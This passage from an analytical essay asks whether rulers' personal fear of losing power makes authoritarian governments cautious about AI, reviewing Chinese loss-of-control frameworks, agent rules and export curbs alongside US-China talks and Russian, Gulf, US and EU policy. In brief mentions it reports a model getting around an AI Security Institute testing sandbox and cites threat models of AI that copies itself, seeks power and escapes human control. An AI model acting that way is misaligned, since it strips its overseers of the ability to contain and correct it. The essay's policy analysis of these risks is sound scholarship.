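A ruler who distrusted everything he did not understand could avoid the danger without being able to estimate it. Egorov and Sonin's model gives this idea some support. As the stakes rise, the ruler takes the precaution more often. In the example above, once falling would be more than about ten and a half times as bad for him as taking the precaution, he does best to take it every time and ignore his advisers. Egorov and Sonin leave such cases aside because they study rulers who want advice. If refusing an AI system meant giving up little, a ruler in that position would refuse it without needing to know q. This is the strongest version of the argument for caution, because it works even if his information is bad.

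A ruler would have reason to distrust autonomous AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that it will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because it can move across borders. Those states already use software that crosses borders to undermine other governments, so their security services should be familiar with the problem.

However, a real ruler, unlike the one in the model, may not know which option is safe. If he fears his guards, he would see the drones as the precaution and over-insure by buying more of them. Distrust of software holds him back only if it is stronger than his distrust of people.

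Suspicion can also lead a ruler to reject true warnings. Joseph Stalin received repeated intelligence reports in 1941 that Germany was about to invade, and dismissed many of them as a British attempt to draw him into the war. Stalin's police had shot several previous heads of military intelligence, and the current one, Filipp Golikov, encouraged this disbelief by labelling such reports doubtful.

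Something similar could happen with AI. A suspicious ruler might be good at finding faults that resemble treachery, such as a hidden way into the system, because he would set rival teams of engineers to look for them. He would be worse at recognising a fault that nobody had planned. If an engineer told him that the drones were behaving oddly, he might first suspect that someone had paid the engineer to say so. Suspicion is therefore more useful before a system is installed than afterwards, and most useful when the ruler distrusts the supplier and has little need of the system.

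## Does the conduct of authoritarian governments fit the argument?

If the fear of exile, prison or death makes rulers careful with AI, their governments' policies should reflect that caution. Among autocracies, rulers with more to fear should demand more controllability before anyone relies on a system, so a personalist ruler with many enemies should ask for more than a party chief who can expect a safe retirement. Rulers should be most demanding where AI helps to run the police, the army or the palace guard, because a failure there could bring them down.

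The conditions a ruler attaches to adopting AI are a better test of the argument than how fast he adopts it, because fear can make him more eager to buy a system that protects him. In the model, a frightened ruler would pay to have the system tested but would resist giving other people the power to switch it off.

### What Chinese officials have said about losing control

Xi Jinping often mentions human control when he discusses AI. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and for constant work to "forestall loss of control". Security was one of his four main points, along with open innovation, respect for different civilizations and international cooperation. He also promised developing countries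 5,000 training places. DigiChina's *Forum*, in which specialists on Chinese technology policy discussed the speech, introduces the conference as a venue for Beijing to pitch its own model of AI development. Xi's call for control was therefore partly an appeal to foreign governments.

Chinese regulators have described the danger in more detail. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), they first included loss of control in an AI safety framework in September 2024. The framework's drafters could not rule out that future AI would obtain resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A year later, version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.

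Version 2.0 of the framework is not binding. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, guided the work, and experts from universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei took part (Sheehan and Singer 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The drafters suggested "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for Chinese readers, partly because the regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of at the United Nations meetings a week later. They add that the first version led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. This suggests that China's concern about AI risks is not only diplomatic, though they judge that China still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks.

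It is harder to tell whose safety the drafters had in mind. Sheehan and Singer see a fear that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's control. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. None of them mentions a danger to Xi himself. But no Chinese official could safely write about Xi's overthrow, so official silence is poor evidence that he doesn't worry about it.

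### What AI may say and what it may do

Sheehan and Singer found that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. The rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, for example, ban content that incites people to overthrow the state and require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They exempt organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public, so a police force running a model on its own computers appears to be exempt.

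Content rules protect a ruler from what citizens might read, but they do little to keep AI systems under the ruler's control. A chatbot that never mentions the killings around Tiananmen Square could run on the same model as a drone that ignores an order to land. The rules may still help indirectly, because regulators who already make companies register and test their models could use the same procedures to check how AI systems behave.

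China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, govern chatbots that imitate a person and form emotional ties with users. Under a draft from December 2025, providers would have had to remind users to take a break after two hours and have a human take over when someone talked about suicide. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Zhao says the principle behind that month's rules on ethics, agents and human-like AI is that AI should assist people and not harm, deceive or exploit them. These rules restrict what AI does, but they protect lonely or vulnerable users, and a ruler worried about his own overthrow would be unlikely to start by regulating companion apps.

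China's guidelines on AI agents, issued in May 2026, fit the argument more closely. The Straits Times reported that regulators list "operational loss of control" as a risk, want developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and want users to keep the final decision. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, high-risk sectors such as health care and public safety will face mandatory standards, registration with the government and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) reported that in July a national standards committee added guidelines requiring organizations to assess an agent's security before using it.

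Stricter conditions for public safety fit the argument, but health care faces the same conditions, and no ruler is known to have lost power because a hospital's software failed. Grouping hospitals with the police makes sense if a government ranks sectors by harm to the public, but a government that ranked them by danger to the ruler would put the police and the army far above hospitals.

The May guidelines also promote the use of agents in the areas where a fearful ruler should be most careful. The newsletter Geopolitechs lists policing, the courts and the guidance of public opinion among the uses they cover. A government can encourage a technology and regulate it at once, and strict conditions may make officials more willing to use it. However, the published conditions are the same for a police station in a small city as for the units that protect the leadership, and any stricter rules for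 those units are secret.

### China's police, army and export rules

At least one Chinese security chief has treated insecurity as a reason to adopt AI faster. In 2021 Chen Yixin, then secretary general of the Communist Party commission that oversees law enforcement, told officers on a tour of Guangdong province to use big data and AI because uncertainties were rising at home and abroad (The Star, 2021).

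Chen is now minister of state security and wants his ministry to be technologically driven and politically loyal, according to StratNews Global. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reported that in April 2026 he described military AI as a key front in great-power rivalry. In September he warned that American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chinese models can also evade controls. The Straits Times reported that in August Kimi K3, from Moonshot, got around a sandbox (a closed testing environment) run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

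Chinese commanders seem to want AI to help them decide faster than their adversaries, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He fears that commanders anywhere could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments first settle which decisions people must make.

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that the draft would bar companies from exporting AI that is good at escaping sandboxes or copying itself, as well as frontier agents used by the military or in core government affairs. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the controls would help keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control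 over key tech* (2026).

But an export ban mainly keeps self-copying AI out of foreign hands. It does not stop a Chinese company from building such systems or a Chinese ministry from using them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that in recent years the ministries have used this export list mostly for technologies whose production China dominates, which gives it leverage over other countries. The draft is therefore better evidence of competition with the United States than of caution about AI at home. The ban on exporting agents used in government could also make a ruler safer, because foreign engineers would find it harder to study those agents for weaknesses.

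### Talks with the United States

Xi and Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 that their governments would discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After they met at the White House in September, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

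After Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that neither government put this in a written statement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but The Standard reported that little further cooperation followed.

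These talks give limited support to the argument. They deal with wars and accidents that would hurt both countries, and even a ruler with no fear of a coup would want to avoid those. Xi has given up little in them so far, and they don't affect how he uses AI to watch his own officers.

### Russia and the Gulf monarchies

Of the leaders compared here, Vladimir Putin may have the most to fear from losing power. He is a personalist ruler at war, the International Criminal Court has issued a warrant for his arrest, and in June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries marched toward Moscow. If the argument is right, Russia should be especially strict about the AI its security services use.

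Russia's public policy points away from caution. In 2017 Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The national AI strategy he approved in 2019 includes safety among its principles, but also technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2023, Russia voted against a resolution asking the UN to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons, but so did India, a democracy. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

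Russia's police and army already use AI. In 2019 Moscow police arrested Nikolay Glukhin, who had ridden the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights, and found that the police had apparently used facial recognition to locate him. Russian forces in Ukraine have used drones whose software can track a target in the last seconds of flight. The forces of Ukraine's elected government have used such drones too, which suggests that the war explains their use more than the type of government does.

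The best Russian evidence for the argument is the reported shutdown of part of Putin's protective surveillance system after Ali Khamenei's death. But Putin's security services feared foreign hackers, and a ruler can guard against hacking without worrying that the AI itself will escape control.

Governments in the Gulf have adopted AI eagerly. In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. Abu Dhabi aims to have an "AI-native" government by 2027, and Dubai's police use facial recognition across the city. The UAE's 2024 AI charter includes human oversight among its principles. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority uses AI to monitor crowds of pilgrims in Mecca.

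An AI adviser in the cabinet resembles the first step in the gradual capture scenario, so a ruler who feared that scenario would presumably hesitate to appoint one. But an adviser cannot issue orders, and ministers may largely ignore it.

Gulf rulers keep AI within the family. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the Emirati president, is the country's national security adviser and chairs G42, its leading AI company. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the state AI company, Humain. This fits the earlier suggestion that a worried ruler will care mostly about loyalty. A brother may not be the safe choice, since most of the deposed Gulf rulers lost power to a brother, son or cousin, but a ruler may trust people outside the family even less.

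### The United States and the European Union

In public, Xi has been more cautious about AI than Trump. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported in September that Xi had urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a similar contrast at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though he also said people had to watch it and be careful. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

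Taken alone, Xi's and Trump's statements fit the argument quite well. But Trump has more personal reason for caution than most elected leaders, since prosecutors charged him in four criminal cases after his first term. He said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to the report of Bessent's November remarks. Many American politicians disagree with him, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

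The European Union is a bigger problem for the argument. Its leaders can usually expect a safe retirement, yet they have imposed binding rules on the companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can comply by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

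American and European leaders face fairly similar dangers after they leave office, but their policies on powerful AI differ about as much as those of China and the United States. Other influences on AI policy must therefore be strong. For example, Europe has few leading AI developers to protect, while the United States has most of them. Such influences also complicate the comparison with Russia, whose government has less reason to regulate frontier models because Russian companies are far from the frontier.

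The European Union's AI Act has a gap similar to the one in China's rules: it does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Since elected governments with nothing to fear from a coup have also kept their security services out of their main AI law, a similar exemption in an autocracy is little evidence that its ruler is protecting himself.

### Other explanations

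Personal danger to rulers is one of several possible reasons why officials are concerned about control. The other reasons lead to somewhat different expectations about what a government will control most tightly.

| Explanation | What the government would control most tightly | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Personal danger to the ruler | AI used by the palace guard, army and secret police | Very little, because these uses are secret |
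| Interests of the ruling party | AI that could weaken the party, whoever leads it | China's frameworks and content rules |
| Censorship | What AI tells the public | Most of China's binding rules |
| Catching up with the United States | Foreign models, and exports that would help rivals | China's draft export rules and warnings about American models |
| Public safety | AI that could injure or exploit many people | China's rules on agents and human-like services |

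The party's interests are the hardest to separate from Xi's own. He leads the party, so almost anything that threatens one threatens the other. Their interests would diverge only if the party could blame him for an AI disaster and replace him. The published frameworks concern harms to the state and humanity, so they fit the party's interests at least as well as his.

The desire to catch up can explain why Chinese officials promote AI and warn about American models at the same time. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Anthropic's appeals to slow AI development a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times, although a country that is behind and a ruler who is afraid of AI should both welcome a slowdown by those ahead. The newspaper may have suspected that a slowdown on American terms would keep China behind, and its reaction suggests that rivalry can outweigh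 caution.

Some of the language may also have come from the experts involved. Chinese researchers read the same work on loss of control as researchers elsewhere, and they would probably include loss of control if an official asked them to list AI's risks. It could therefore appear in a Chinese framework even if Xi does not fear it.

### Evidence that could separate them

The most direct test would compare rulers within one type of autocracy by how secure they are. Chinese companies sell similar surveillance systems to many governments, so the technology would be roughly constant. A researcher could collect the contracts and check whether each buyer demanded access to the software's code, a second team of testers and a way to shut the system down without the supplier. If personal danger makes rulers more cautious, those facing a higher risk of a coup should ask for more of these protections.

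Even with complete data, a study would have few rulers to compare. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, counts about 90 autocracies today. Suppose that 45 have secure rulers and 45 have insecure ones, and that half of the secure rulers demand strict safeguards. About 77% of the insecure rulers would have to do so for a study to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The study could easily miss a smaller difference, and dividing the autocracies by type would leave fewer countries in each comparison.

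Insecure rulers also want AI to protect them more, which would blur the comparison. It would be better to compare rulers who face about the same risk of ouster but different penalties for it. In 2023, for example, Kazakh lawmakers repealed the law that gave former president Nursultan Nazarbayev special protections, so his successor now has more reason to doubt that a promise of immunity will last. If the successor demanded stricter tests for the AI that guards him while his risk of losing power stayed the same, that would support the argument.

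Researchers could compare a country's AI policy before and after a coup attempt. The Wagner mutiny is an obvious case, but Russia was also fighting a large war and spending heavily on military technology, so any change in its AI policy could have other causes. Researchers would need to compare Russia with a similar country that had no mutiny, and no other country is very similar. They would also have to distinguish how much AI the ruler bought from the conditions he placed on it.

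China is an even less certain case. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general. This could mean that Xi feared a rival, or that he was secure enough to remove one. The loss-of-control frameworks appeared in 2024 and 2025, so they can't be a response to the announcement.

A change of leader could help show whether China's controls on AI in the security services stem from the party's interests or from Xi's personal danger. If a successor with less to fear kept the same controls, the party's interests would be the better explanation. If he relaxed them, and the technology had not changed much, Xi's danger would be the more likely one.

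The rules for AI around the leader would be the best evidence, but governments keep them secret. Former guards, engineers who leave the country and contractors might describe some of them. If a regime falls, its archives could show more, as the files of East Germany's secret police did after 1989.
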